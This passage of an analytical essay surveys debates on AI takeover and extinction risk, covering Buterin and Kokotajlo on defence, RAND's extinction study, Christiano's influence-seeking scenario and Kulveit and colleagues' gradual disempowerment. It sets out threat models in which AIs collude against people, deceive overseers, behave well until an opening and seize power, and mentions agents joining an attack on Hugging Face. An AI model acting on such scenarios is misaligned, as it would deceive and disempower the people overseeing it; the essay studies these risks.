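In her timetable, she passes quickly over the difficulties with hands, repairs and chip factories that Lee raised. She also moves from what machines could do to what governments would let them do. A government could keep officers in command of slower weapons and accept the disadvantage, but this would be hard if a hostile neighbour didn't do the same. At that point, the backstory of *The Terminator*, in which the government hands over its weapons, would be one of the more realistic parts of the film.

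The danger could also come before AI has supremacy. In *AI 2027*, the generals accept automated weapons in 2028, while people still build the factories, because each side believes the other is about to do the same.

### Would anybody fight back?

In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argues that the scenario makes the losing side strangely passive. In his view, the leading AI gains almost godlike powers while everyone else's defences do not improve, even though medicine in the same story has cured cancer and ageing by 2029. He says that if the strongest AI can cover forests and fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can install some sensors and air filters.

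Buterin tests this on the biological attack that ends the story. Better air could cut the spread of an airborne disease by a factor of 4, immediate warnings to infected people by a factor of 3, and stronger immune systems by a factor of 1.5. Together these would cut it by a factor of 18, and Buterin gives a range of 10 to 20. He says this would stop even measles. But someone with measles infects perhaps 12 to 18 others in a population without immunity, so a tenfold cut would leave it spreading slowly, and only the upper end of his range would reliably stop it. His argument doesn't require a perfect defence, though, because an AI that already held a powerful position might decide not to risk an attack that had a high chance of even partly failing.

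His defences would work only if local authorities ran their own physical security and the AI could not hack all of them at once and did not control what everyone reads. He is optimistic about defending against hacking, because programmers with equally good AI could find the flaws in their software before releasing it. He wants people to have AI systems on their own devices that are loyal to them and protect them from persuasion. Equipping everybody would take too long, but equipping politicians, officials and key programmers might be enough.

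Kokotajlo (2025) replied to him in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* that nobody in the story ever learns how to make an AI loyal to anyone, so there is no trustworthy second-strongest AI to install the filters. The leading companies in the story have also bought, joined or crushed their competitors. Kokotajlo would welcome a secure French power grid, but he argued that France would still have to defeat an army built by the world's two largest economies. He conceded that a real conflict would probably be messier than the one in the story, and that slower progress would leave more time to build defences.

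Yudkowsky, who hadn't yet read Buterin's essay, doubted that anyone would build the defences in time. He asked where he could find the AI that talks people out of delusions that chatbots have encouraged, and why nobody had built it beforehand. That is a good question for anyone who assumes that defence will keep up by itself, but Buterin doesn't quite assume this, because he describes what should happen and admits that it may not.

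Much then depends on how far ahead the leading AI is. Buterin told the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours that if every AI improves exponentially, the ratios between them stay the same. But if growth itself speeds up, a small lead widens. In the scenario, OpenBrain's AIs make a year of ordinary progress every week, so a rival two months behind is behind by nearly nine years of ordinary progress.

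The evidence on this point now supports Buterin more than it did. Kokotajlo's team had assumed that OpenBrain's competitors would be three to nine months behind, but found in early 2026 that the top American companies were within about two months of one another. Kokotajlo had said he would feel more optimistic if several companies stayed within three months of the lead even during an explosion of progress. So far they have stayed that close only during ordinary progress. He also said at least one of them would need an AI it could trust, and he expected the race to make companies skimp on the work this requires.

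### Whose side would the other AIs take?

Rivalry between AIs might protect people even if no company had a trustworthy AI. Karnofsky thinks it wouldn't if the AIs preferred to work together, because the outcome would then depend on the strength of all AIs against all people. Lukas Finnveden, who joined the discussion of Buterin's essay, agreed. A government might buy military AI from several companies so that no single system controlled every unit, but the systems might all have goals their makers didn't intend, and they could overthrow people and divide the spoils.

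Tom Davidson, who co-wrote Forethought's note on the industrial explosion, asked why the AIs wouldn't side with people instead. Only one AI would need to inform on the others, and people could offer it a reward. People could also use courts and contracts, while AIs that had all agreed to lie and break the law would have little reason to trust one another.

Whether an AI would prefer a reward from people to attempting a takeover depends partly on the reward's size. Suppose n AIs would share everything equally after a successful takeover, the takeover has a chance q of succeeding, and they get nothing if it fails. An AI that valued each extra unit of resources equally would prefer a guaranteed offer from people only if the offer was larger than q/n of everything. With three AIs and an even chance of success, that is about 17% of the world's future resources. An AI that valued a modest amount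 nearly as much as a vast one would settle for much less.

Finnveden thought people were unlikely to make a credible offer on the larger scale, even if it would save them. He also expected that people would eventually be unable to judge which AI was telling the truth about the others. Another participant, Thane Ruthenis, argued that people could never enforce a bargain with a superintelligence, which would betray them once they stopped being useful. That objection is strongest against an AI that is already more capable than everyone. A somewhat less capable AI, still running on computers that people control, would have more reason to keep its side of the bargain.

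The attack on Hugging Face gives Davidson only a little support. Some agents refused to join in, which shows that even copies of the same model don't always cooperate. But most of the established members of the message board took part, and OpenAI stopped its runs because of a security alert, not an informer.

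## Could an AI kill everyone if it tried?

An AI that took power with human help might leave everyone alive. Killing everyone is a separate task, and people who warn of extinction have often been vague about how an AI would do it. In 2023 hundreds of AI researchers and other public figures signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Freethink's *If we’re going to label AI an “extinction risk”* criticized such warnings for leaving readers with "a generic sense of alarm" and no specific pathway to extinction.

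The probabilities people quote are vague too. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that some people who estimate "p(doom)", the chance of an AI catastrophe, mean extinction, while others mean the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025) cites a survey of 2,778 AI researchers in which between 38% and 51%, depending on the wording, saw at least a 10% chance of extinction "or an equivalently bad outcome", which some of them may have taken to include a permanent dictatorship.

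RAND, an American research organisation known for its work on nuclear strategy during the Cold War, tried to be more exact. Its May 2025 report, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* by Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon, examines whether an AI could succeed in killing everyone, leaving aside whether it would try.

Vermeer explains the team's method in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. They started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too numerous, adaptable and widely spread. They then tried to disprove it by working out how an AI might use nuclear weapons, disease or the climate to kill everyone. They did not count scenarios that left survivors.

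Failing to find a counterexample in three cases would not confirm such a hypothesis, though one good counterexample would refute it. The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit group that tries to raise awareness of these dangers, objected that a very capable AI need not stick to those three methods. That is true, but even a superhuman AI would have a limited number of physical means, and the Observatory did not work out a fourth case.

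### Nuclear war, disease and a hotter planet

The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* lists three ways the RAND team thought AI could start a nuclear war. A government could put AI into the chain of command, AI could deceive the people in it, or AI could take control of the weapons without permission. The first is close to what happens in *The Terminator*, and the Observatory notes that the study treats the other two as serious risks. But the team found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction by starting a nuclear war. Vermeer thinks some people would probably survive even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 nuclear warheads.

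Other specialists also doubt that today's nuclear weapons could kill everyone. Ladish, in *Nuclear war is unlikely to cause human extinction*, puts the chance of a full-scale exchange doing so at less than 1%. Geist, another RAND researcher, said in The Debrief's *Navigating Humanity's Greatest Challenge Yet* that today's weapons probably couldn't do it, but that a determined country could build an arsenal that plausibly could. An arms race could therefore change the finding.

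The team could not determine whether an engineered pandemic was a likely extinction risk, but they could not rule it out. Vermeer goes further in his article, calling pandemics a plausible extinction threat. The main obstacle is that some communities would isolate themselves once they saw what was happening, and the AI would have to reach them too. Experts disagree widely about this danger even without a hostile AI. According to ÓhÉigeartaigh, the philosopher Toby Ord puts the risk from engineered pandemics as high as 1 in 30 for the coming century, while Snyder-Beattie and Millett consider extinction from them extremely unlikely.

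The third case is malicious geoengineering, in which somebody deliberately heats the planet until nobody can live on it. The team concluded that ordinary climate change would not do this, but that mass-producing much stronger greenhouse gases could. They called this "a true extinction threat" that might refute their own hypothesis, but admitted it was unclear what AI would contribute. Anyone who tried it, with or without AI, would have to hide an enormous industrial project from the rest of the world.

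### Why 99.99% is not enough

Extinction is a far higher bar than catastrophe. If a cause kills a share s of a population of P people, the number left is

P · (1 − s).

If 99.99% of 8 billion people died, 800,000 would survive. Vermeer thinks a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species. The table applies Vermeer's two figures and some death rates that ÓhÉigeartaigh collects to a population of 8 billion.

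| Share killed | Survivors | Where the share comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 1% to 5% | 7.6 to 7.9 billion | The 1918 influenza pandemic |
| About 63% | 3 billion | One model of a nuclear war between the United States and Russia |
| 90% | 800 million | Epidemics among the indigenous peoples of the Americas after Europeans arrived |
| 99.99% | 800,000 | Vermeer's hypothetical disease |
| 99.99996% | About 3,000 | Roughly the smallest population Vermeer thinks could recover |

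A war that killed five billion people would be the worst event in history, but it would still fall far short of extinction. The last few people are also the hardest to kill, because they tend to be those a disaster cannot easily reach. A disease that killed 99.99% of the people it infected, but failed to infect one person in 200, would leave about 41 million alive.

The number of survivors can overstate how safe humanity is, though. ÓhÉigeartaigh points out that a catastrophe could cause extinction without killing everyone if the survivors could not feed themselves or have children. If the 800,000 survivors lived in groups of fifty that never met, no group would come close to Vermeer's minimum. The RAND team also warned that a much smaller population would be more vulnerable to the next disaster. Even so, ÓhÉigeartaigh calls total extinction "a very high bar" for several of these threats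 combined.

### What an AI would need

Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon concluded that an AI would fail to cause extinction unless it had all of the following:

1. The objective of causing extinction.
2. Control over key physical systems, such as weapons or factories.
3. The ability to persuade or deceive people into helping, and to avoid detection.
4. The ability to keep running without human maintainers.

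The fourth requirement is a form of self-sufficiency. After society collapsed, the AI would still have to deal with the survivors while power stations stopped as their staff died. AI Impacts called killing everyone suicide for the AI because of this same dependence. But RAND's requirement is easier to meet than Cotra's, because the AI would only have to outlast the remaining people, not multiply. An AI running on salvaged chips and solar panels might manage that. If it had already made the planet uninhabitable, it might not have to outlast them, since the survivors would die whether or not it was still running. So this requirement may be too strict for an AI that does not care about its own future.

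RAND's four requirements probably offer less protection than their number suggests, because the last three are likely to go together. A system that could run factories and hide its plans would presumably also be good at building robots. RAND gives no probabilities, but suppose for illustration that an AI had a 1 in 10 chance of meeting each requirement. Its chance of meeting all four would be 1 in 10,000 if the requirements were independent, but 1 in 100 if the last three always came together. Vermeer himself thinks somebody could plausibly create an AI that meets all four, perhaps unintentionally.

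The first requirement is the most doubtful. Vermeer says none of the team's scenarios could happen by accident. But *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes a scenario in which nobody intends to kill anyone. Robots become the main producers and consumers, solar panels and other machine infrastructure replace farms because they are more profitable, and most of the remaining people starve. In another scenario, states program drone fleets to strike back whenever an enemy crosses a line, and a series of overreactions grows into a world war. The states are willing to kill their enemies, but none wants to end the species.

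These stories expose a gap in the RAND team's argument about intent. Vermeer and his colleagues gave reasons to think that three methods require somebody who wants extinction, but other methods might not. A machine economy that took over the world's farmland for decades could starve people merely by using the land for something else. The stories do not quite refute the RAND team, though, because Critch and Tsimerman also count disasters that kill almost everyone, and such a disaster could leave 800,000 people alive.

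### Power first, extinction later

The Observatory's main objection is that RAND has the order of events backwards. In RAND's study, an AI sets out to kill everyone while people still run the world. The Observatory replied that conquerors rarely work that way, since they only have to show enough strength to end resistance. It cited the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940, which killed 1,150 people, about 0.01% of the Dutch population. The Netherlands then surrendered. Once an AI held power, it would have as long as it liked, and it could order some people to make weapons or kill others, as governments have done in past genocides. On this view, takeover is the hard step, and extinction could follow later by almost any method.

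If the whole world surrendered after losing the same share of its population as the Netherlands lost in the bombing of Rotterdam, about a million deaths would be enough to subdue it. Rotterdam can't support that calculation, because the German army had already been fighting its way through the Netherlands for four days and could carry out further threats. The Blitz killed about 43,000 civilians in Britain, a share of the population roughly seven times as high, but no army had landed and Britain fought on. An AI would need robots or obedient people to do the German army's job.

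The example is bad, but the general argument still holds. An AI that already governed would control factories and have much less to hide. Isolated communities might escape a sudden pandemic, but they would be much worse off if the AI could spend a century looking for them.

One reader objected that losing control to an AI does not make it any easier to wipe people out with nuclear weapons. The warheads would indeed be no more powerful, but a ruling AI could have people build more of them or use some other method. The objection therefore supports only the study's narrow finding about today's arsenals.

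The Observatory does not dispute the calculations about human survival. Its scenario requires people to live through the takeover and follow orders, whereas Yudkowsky imagined everyone dying in the same second. The Observatory also approves of RAND's decision to study what an AI could do instead of what it would want. It admits that its own scenario is speculative and that calculation could do little to prove or disprove it.

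The Observatory doesn't show that a takeover would lead to extinction, either. In the argument that AI threatens humanity, *AI Survival Stories* separates the premise that AI systems will become extremely powerful from the premise that they will then destroy humanity. The Observatory explains how a powerful AI could kill everyone but gives no reason to expect that it would. A ruling AI might find people useful, harmless, or worth protecting for their own sake.

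Unlimited time doesn't fill this gap. Suppose that in any year the AI has a small chance h of starting to kill everyone, that people have a small chance r of regaining control, and that neither chance changes. The probability that extinction comes first is then about

h / (h + r).

If people can never regain control, r is zero, and extinction is eventually certain as long as h is above zero. If r and h are equal, the probability of extinction is one half, and if r is ten times h, it is about 9%. The Observatory expects a loss of control to be permanent, which may be right for an AI with its own robots and power stations but is less obvious for one that still relies on millions of people. If the AI never has a reason to kill everyone, h is zero and the risk does not grow with time.

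Another defence of RAND is that the team deliberately studied only extinction and offered no reassurance about lesser harms. That is fair. The study supports scepticism about sudden extinction from today's starting point, when people still run the power stations and nobody has handed an AI the weapons. It provides little evidence about whether an AI could take power and keep people alive. RAND has also looked at a related problem. In *Infinite Potential*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, including Vermeer, report on exercises built around a robot insurgency.

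Vermeer also argues against shutting AI development down, because people care a great deal about its benefits and the catastrophe is highly uncertain. The three cases can't establish this, since the team did not weigh those benefits against the harm of disasters short of extinction. He would rather cut nuclear arsenals, restrict the most dangerous greenhouse gases, watch more closely for pandemics and invest in AI safety research. The Observatory dismisses RAND's position as "wait and see", which is unfair given these proposals. But most of them would make people harder to kill, and only the safety research is aimed at stopping an AI from taking power.

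## How could people lose control without any seizure of power?

Some researchers think people could lose control without an AI system ever acting against them, as it does in the earlier scenarios when it breaks into a network, recruits helpers or releases a disease. Companies, governments and households would hand over one task after another to AI, each for a sensible reason, until they could no longer take the tasks back.

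### A whimper and a bang

Paul Christiano published a well-known early version, *What failure looks like*, in March 2019. It describes a slow ending and a sudden one, which he expects to interact. He says failure probably won't look like the stereotype of a powerful, malicious AI system that takes its creators by surprise.

Christiano's account of a gradual loss of control starts from the fact that machine learning works best on goals people can measure. A system can learn to persuade Bob to vote for Alice by trying many messages and seeing which ones work. It can't learn in the same way to help Bob decide whether he ought to vote for her, because nobody can score the answer. Christiano expects AI to widen the gap between how well people can pursue these two kinds of goal. A police force that used AI to reduce complaints might at first succeed by preventing crime, and later by hiding its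 failures and discouraging people from complaining. Officials would notice some of this and choose better measures. But as the systems grew more complicated, people would need AI to check the measures too, and that AI would also be pursuing something easy to measure. People might never all agree that things had gone wrong, partly because they really would be getting richer for a while.

In the sudden ending, some AI systems seek influence. Training keeps systems that score well, and a system seeking influence would score well because good work would earn it more responsibility. If people couldn't tell such systems from honest ones, they would put both kinds in charge of companies, police forces and armies. The systems would behave well until a war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack gave them an opening, and then many would fail at once. There might also be no disaster, and a general might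 just find one day that the automated army ignored an order.

This sudden ending depends on instrumental convergence and shares its weaknesses, but the slow ending doesn't require any AI to want power. In a December 2021 interview on AXRP, Christiano said people could not reverse course once they had delegated their work to something like 100 billion AI employees. By then, he said, they would have no other options, and almost everybody doing anything in the world would be an AI that didn't want the change undone.

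Carl Shulman, another researcher, objected in the comments on the 2019 post that its wording hid the robot armies and had misled the journalist Dylan Matthews. Shulman also doubted that the slow ending could last. He argued that people whose AI mostly did what they wanted would use it to build better AI and undo the damage, while people who had lost the power to do that would soon lose everything else. Christiano conceded that the slow phase might be brief, with robots taking over perhaps a year or so later, so "gradual" refers mainly to how people lose control rather than how long it takes.

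### Many small disasters

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh named the two kinds of risk decisive and accumulative. A decisive risk comes from an abrupt, large-scale event that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. An accumulative risk comes from smaller disruptions that build up and weaken society until some trigger causes a collapse from which it can't recover. She compares accumulative risk to climate change, in which each emission seems minor.

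Her example is set in 2040. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have made public debate nearly impossible. Criminals have taken over smart fridges and mirrors and use them to attack power grids. Small laboratories can design pathogens with AI, and governments watch everyone. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Each problem might be manageable alone, but it makes the others harder to manage.

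Her account gives people who worry about present harms and people who worry about extinction a reason to work on the same problems. Unlike Christiano's, it describes a catastrophe without an AI takeover, because a collapse that destroyed the power grid would stop the AI systems too. It still ends with a sudden event, although a modest one could be enough.

### Why institutions look after people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of how people could lose control without a collapse. It offers two reasons why economies, cultures and states serve people as well as they do. People deliberately steer these systems by voting, striking or boycotting companies, and the systems have always needed people to function. Kulveit and colleagues think the second reason matters more, and that it is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society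 that didn't need people.

In the economy of a rich country, for example, a person can reliably buy coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas benefit from supplying it. The customer has money because she does something useful for other people. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70% of economic output, and pay for work has stayed near 60% for over a century. If AI did the work more cheaply, most of that pay would go to whoever owned the AI, and firms would have less reason to produce what ordinary people wanted.

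People could lose control without any company intending it. A firm that insisted on having people check every decision would lose business to one that didn't. Companies can copy a trained AI but not a trained accountant. People might also stop learning a profession they expected AI to take over, which would make human professionals scarcer and AI more attractive.

Culture has depended on human believers to spread ideas, so an ideology that destroyed its followers tended to disappear with them. AI systems that wrote, recommended and discussed ideas with one another could keep a harmful idea going whatever it did to people. Kulveit and colleagues see an early hint of this in "Sydney", a volatile personality that appeared in Microsoft's chatbot in 2023 and did little harm. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts became training data, and unrelated models can now imitate it after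 a few lines of prompting.

States have needed taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Even a dictator needs police officers to obey, and they may refuse to fire on their neighbours. An automated police force wouldn't refuse, and it might stop a protest before it began. If AI drafted and interpreted laws, they might become too complicated for people to use without more AI.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people live well but decide less and less, perhaps on a generous basic income in a booming economy. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run firms outbid people for land and energy, and people struggle to afford necessities. This could end in extinction, even if no AI ever tried to kill anyone. Relative disempowerment might be pleasant, and some people would presumably accept it, but they would have no way to object if it became absolute.

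### A government that no longer needs its workers

An invented country shows how the change might work. Suppose it taxes wages at 30% and profits at 15%. If its output is Y and workers receive a share s of that, the government collects

R = 0.30 · s · Y + 0.15 · (1 − s) · Y.

The table shows what happens to each 100 units of output as automation reduces the workers' share.

| Workers' share of output | Tax from wages | Tax from profits | Total | Part that comes from wages |
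|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 18 | 6 | 24 | 75% |
| 30% | 9 | 10.5 | 19.5 | 46% |
| 10% | 3 | 13.5 | 16.5 | 18% |
| 2% | 0.6 | 14.7 | 15.3 | 4% |

The government collects less tax on each unit of output, but its total revenue may still rise. If automation doubled output while the workers' share fell to 10%, revenue would rise from 24 to 33. The government could tax automated firms more heavily and pay everyone a basic income, which many voters would welcome.

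The danger is that people would lose leverage over the government while it gained leverage over them. A general strike today would stop the factories as well as the wages, so the government would lose far more than the 75% of its revenue that comes from wages. If the firms ran without staff, the same strike would cost it at most 18% of its revenue in the third row. Meanwhile, people would depend on the government's monthly payment, which it could reduce or withhold. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden: redistribution solves the economic problem by making people rely more on the state, just as the state's reasons to serve them are weakening.

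The calculation also shows where the argument could fail. If the workers who still earned that 10% ran the power stations, they could stop everything by going on strike. Their bargaining power would depend on how easily they could be replaced, which their share of wages doesn't measure. People would also still have the vote, and their votes would count regardless of who paid the taxes, unless the government stopped holding elections or ignored the results.

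### What oil states can and can't show

Kulveit and colleagues cite rentier states as evidence that a government might become less responsive to its citizens if it didn't need their taxes. These states live mainly on income such as oil revenue. The idea is that such a government can buy the loyalty of the army and leading families, and that people who pay no tax have less of a claim to be consulted.

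Political scientists have argued for decades over whether this is true. In 2001 Michael Ross compared 113 countries and found that those with more oil wealth tended to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed individual countries over much longer periods and reported in 2011 that growing reliance on oil had not made them less democratic. Ross and Jørgen Andersen replied that the harm appears only from around 1980, after governments had taken most of the oil money away from foreign companies. If that is right, who receives the income from AI matters a great deal. A government that owned the automated firms would resemble a modern oil state, while one that only taxed a few very powerful firms might have more to fear from those firms than from its voters.

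Norway remained a democracy after it found oil in 1969. Its parliament, courts and parties were already well established, which suggests that institutions built before a windfall can survive it. But most Norwegians still work and pay tax, so Norway's example is not evidence that these institutions could survive without workers.

The Gulf states are a harder case for Kulveit and colleagues' argument that a state's need for labour protects people. Nearly nine in ten residents of Qatar and the United Arab Emirates are foreigners, who do most of the work and have almost no political rights. Slave economies also needed the people they enslaved. The argument can therefore apply only to workers whom the state can neither coerce nor easily replace.

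The comparison with oil states understates the danger in one respect, though, because oil states still need human soldiers and police, which a fully automated state wouldn't. The comparison makes it plausible that a government could gradually become less responsive to people it doesn't need to tax, especially where democracy is already weak. It can't show that this would happen everywhere or be permanent.

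### How one loss leads to another

Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions can influence one another harmfully just as easily as they can correct one another. People normally expect correction, with governments regulating companies and public opinion restraining governments. But for decades, the tobacco industry used its profits to sway both lawmakers and public attitudes.

In the invented country above, automated firms could use their profits to oppose higher taxes. If they also ran the systems that people got their news from, they could persuade voters that the taxes were a bad idea. The government might respond by taking control of those systems, which would give it more power over what citizens believed. Giving citizens more direct power over the government wouldn't necessarily help if AI had already shaped their opinions.

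Automated companies might also come to prefer trading with one another. In a 2023 taxonomy of AI risks that Kulveit and colleagues quote, Critch and Russell describe a "production web" of such companies, which trade faster with each other than with human firms. Once these companies could supply all of one another's needs, they would have no commercial reason to keep people alive. A company outside the web would have to join it or lose business.

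### Which steps have evidence?

The account is a chain, and the evidence covers mainly its early links. The table lists what people have observed so far.

| Step | Observed | Still conjecture |
|---|---|---|
| People hand tasks and choices to AI | Software does much of the work in trading, logistics and product recommendation, and companies sell AI agents | That people will hand over most important decisions |
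| Pay for work shrinks as a share of output | Nothing clear: the American share has long been stable | That it will fall towards zero |
| AI takes over roles in culture and friendship | People use AI companions, and readers in one experiment preferred AI poems to human ones | That people will lose their influence over which ideas spread |
| States stop needing taxpayers, soldiers and officials | Only partial comparisons, such as oil states | That any state will reach this point |
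| Losses in one area cause losses in others | Industries have used their profits to influence laws and opinion | That the losses will keep feeding one another |
| People can't reverse the process | Nothing: OpenAI could still shelve a model in September 2026 | The whole step |

*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) describes recent evidence for the friendship step, a controlled study in which Nozawa and colleagues placed robots in family homes. The robots couldn't talk, but offered warmth and physical contact. Children bonded with them within days and turned to them for comfort while separated from their mothers. This shows how readily people may accept AI in intimate roles, but not that they lose any control over society by doing so.

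Steady wages are weaker evidence against the theory than they seem. In a model that Kulveit and colleagues adapt from the economists Korinek and Suh, wages rise at first, because partial automation makes the remaining workers more productive, and collapse only shortly before machines can do everything. This makes the theory hard to test in time using wages, so Kulveit and colleagues want other measures, such as AI's share of economic output, the fraction of major company decisions that AI makes, and how much money AI systems spend without supervision. A sustained rise in these measures would support the theory, which would look much less likely if they stayed low while AI kept improving.

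### Would people put up with it?

In an August 2026 critique, Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues that the accounts by Kasirzadeh and by Kulveit and colleagues portray people as far too passive. He writes that both accounts include many feedback loops that make matters worse but leave out those that would slow the process down, such as organised resistance and open conflict.

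Jedlička points to the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and to farm workers who smashed threshing machines in the 1830s. He sees similar resistance beginning today. In 2023 American screenwriters went on strike and demanded protection from AI. Opponents of AI have since gone on hunger strike and tried to sabotage new models by putting misleading material into their training data. Many of the workers now at risk are skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than the Luddites were.

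Jedlička also argues that people respond to what they expect, not only to events. If enough customers believe that a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. Similarly, fear of very powerful AI could produce laws or unrest that change how AI develops before any such system exists. He calls this a "social singularity". A widely believed forecast of disempowerment might therefore help to prevent it.

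Countries will also respond differently. Jedlička expects the European Union's tradition of worker protection to reduce some of the disruption, and the Chinese Communist Party to keep tight control of AI for its own reasons. These differences make a single worldwide slide into disempowerment seem less likely.

The word "only" is a little unfair. Christiano had already imagined populist campaigns for reform, which he expected to be badly aimed, and countries that slowed AI down, which he expected to fall behind. Kulveit and colleagues also ask whether people would notice and coordinate, and they propose remedies such as taxing AI revenue, requiring human oversight of critical decisions, and giving people AI delegates to argue for their interests. They expect companies to evade the restrictions and say that nobody has a plausible plan for stopping the process. But they devote far more space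 to the pressures than to the resistance. They think societies adapted to earlier machines because those machines took over only narrow tasks and people were still needed for the rest, so they don't count on societies adapting to AI.

A simple model shows what the two sides disagree about. Let x be the share of influence over society that people hold. Each year, AI takes a fraction a of it. People win some back, and they need two things to do so: something to recover, 1 − x, and enough remaining influence to fight with, x. If k measures how hard they fight, the yearly change is

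k · x · (1 − x) − a · x.

When k is larger than a, people's influence settles at 1 − a/k. Otherwise it shrinks towards zero. Suppose k is 20% a year. If AI takes 5% of people's influence each year, they end up with 75% of it. If it takes 15%, they end up with 25%, and if it takes 20% or more, their influence shrinks towards zero. Jedlička accuses his opponents of setting k to zero, which would amount to assuming that people lose control. But resistance doesn't guarantee that people keep control, because a society that looked stable could fail quite quickly as AI improved and the value of a increased.

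The Luddites are a mixed precedent for the same reason. Jedlička admits that their direct impact was short-lived. The British government sent thousands of soldiers to suppress them and made machine-breaking punishable by death. British workers did better later, when they could form unions and vote, and employers still needed them. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, a protest movement has its best chance before AI replaces most workers.

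Conflict could also speed up the loss of control. A government frightened by unrest might automate its police sooner, and Jedlička accepts that a failed revolt could strengthen those in power. His more modest conclusion, that the future is likely to be less smooth than the gradual accounts suggest, is hard to dispute. He allows that events might still follow those accounts for a long time before any revolt, and he doesn't rule out a separate takeover attempt by AI.

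### What if AI is a normal technology?

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, expect AI's effects to spread over decades and think people can remain in control throughout. They argue that people should treat AI as a tool and not as a separate species. They still consider AI important, since they also call electricity and the internet normal.

Their argument depends on separating several things that people often call progress. A laboratory can improve a model in months, but somebody then has to build useful products from it, customers have to learn to use them, and organisations have to change how they work. In a talk about the essay, Narayanan illustrated this with programming, where a language model is an invention, an AI code editor is a product, and individuals making simple apps with AI are early adopters. Factory owners took decades to get the full benefit of electric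 motors because they first had to rearrange their factories.

Slow adoption weakens the case for a sudden takeover, but gradual disempowerment doesn't require speed. The blogger oliviahelens similarly objects in *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) that a gradual impact would not make AI like earlier technologies. Electric motors could not do the factory manager's job, whereas AI might.

Whether people would stay in control matters more, and the two accounts partly address different questions about it. Narayanan and Kapoor consider whether an organisation can supervise the AI it uses. Kulveit and colleagues accept that it might, but argue that most people could still lose their influence even if every AI did what its owner asked, because the owners would be competing. For example, a bank that supervises its AI perfectly may still sack its staff and lobby against a tax on automation.

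If every AI obeys its owner, however, somebody is still in charge, and the result looks more like rule by a few rich people than loss of control to AI. It would be terrible for everyone else, but the owners could still switch the machines off. For humanity to lose control, the owners must lose it too. Christiano thinks they might, because AI advisers would manage what they knew about their own companies. Kulveit and colleagues cite an argument by Beren Millidge that the English landed aristocracy lost power to industrial entrepreneurs despite starting with far more wealth. Both arguments suggest that ownership might not be enough to keep control, but the aristocrats lost power to other people, so their example doesn't show whether owners would lose power to their own machines.

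Slow adoption also gives people time to notice problems and fight back. In the model above, it corresponds to a small *a*. Narayanan and Kapoor reject fast takeoff, the idea that AI could become vastly more capable within a short time, so *AI as Normal Technology* doesn't try to describe the world beyond the period it covers. That limit is sensible for a forecast, but it leaves the argument about the later stages of gradual disempowerment largely unanswered.

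### Did the goalposts move?

A sceptic may find this change of argument suspicious. People first warned about killer robots, and when critics pointed out that robots can barely load a machine without help, the warning shifted to tax revenue and friendship with chatbots. No evidence about robots could count against the new warning.

The dates don't support the simplest version of this charge. Kasirzadeh traces the fear of machine domination to the novelist Samuel Butler, whose 1863 letter to a New Zealand newspaper described a gradual process: "day by day we are becoming more subservient to them". Butler expected people to maintain the machines. In a single 2002 paper, Bostrom warned both that a superintelligence might annihilate humanity and that slow evolution might erode human values. He called the slow ending a whimper, the word Christiano later used.

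| Date | Work | How people lose control |
|---|---|---|
| 1863 | Butler's letter | Gradually |
| 1984 | *The Terminator* | Suddenly |
| 2002 | Bostrom's paper on existential risks | Either way |
| March 2019 | Christiano's post | Either way |
| 2022 | Yudkowsky's scenario in which everyone falls dead at once | Suddenly |
| January 2024 | Kasirzadeh's paper | Gradually, ending in a collapse |
| January 2025 | Kulveit and colleagues' paper | Gradually |
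| May 2025 | RAND's study of extinction | Through a deliberate attempt, which RAND finds very difficult |

Christiano's post predates the main recent arguments about robots and power stations, including RAND's study and the 2026 debate between Cotra and Lee, so it cannot have been written to evade them.

The emphasis has changed, though. Kasirzadeh calls the sudden version the conventional view, and Kulveit and colleagues wrote in 2025 that most discussion still concerned misuse or an abrupt takeover. Critics who attacked that version were answering what most of their opponents said. They can fairly object if someone who predicted a sudden takeover switches to the gradual account and stays just as worried. Suppose someone puts the chance of a sudden takeover at 8% and the chance of a gradual loss at 4%, and treats them as separate outcomes. If the physical objections persuade her to halve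 the first figure, her total should fall from 12% to 8%. To keep it at 12%, she would need new evidence for the gradual account.

### People would build the machines

Gradual disempowerment avoids several objections to the Terminator picture. It doesn't require AI to have a survival instinct or hate people. AI wouldn't have to hide chip factories, because companies would build them openly and governments might subsidise them. AI Impacts' argument that an AI would doom itself by killing its workers doesn't apply while those workers are alive and working.

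The gradual account still depends on whether robots can do the work. Robots' worn joints and clumsy hands, and the unwritten knowledge of chip engineers, would hold back a company just as they would a rogue AI. These obstacles also bear on the account's central claim, that institutions look after people because they need them. As long as 22.6 million people keep the world's electricity running, governments and firms will need at least those people, who by that logic should keep some of their influence.

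The physical objections therefore postpone the complete version of gradual disempowerment, perhaps for a long time. In a passage that Kulveit and colleagues quote, Critch gives a 50% chance that people will gradually cede control to AI in a way that leads to extinction, mostly in the 2030s. He expects this to happen through the automation of enough industries to sustain an economy without people. His dates fit Cotra's median estimate of about ten years until AI is self-sufficient. If Lee's median of fifty years is more accurate, Critch's dates are decades too early.

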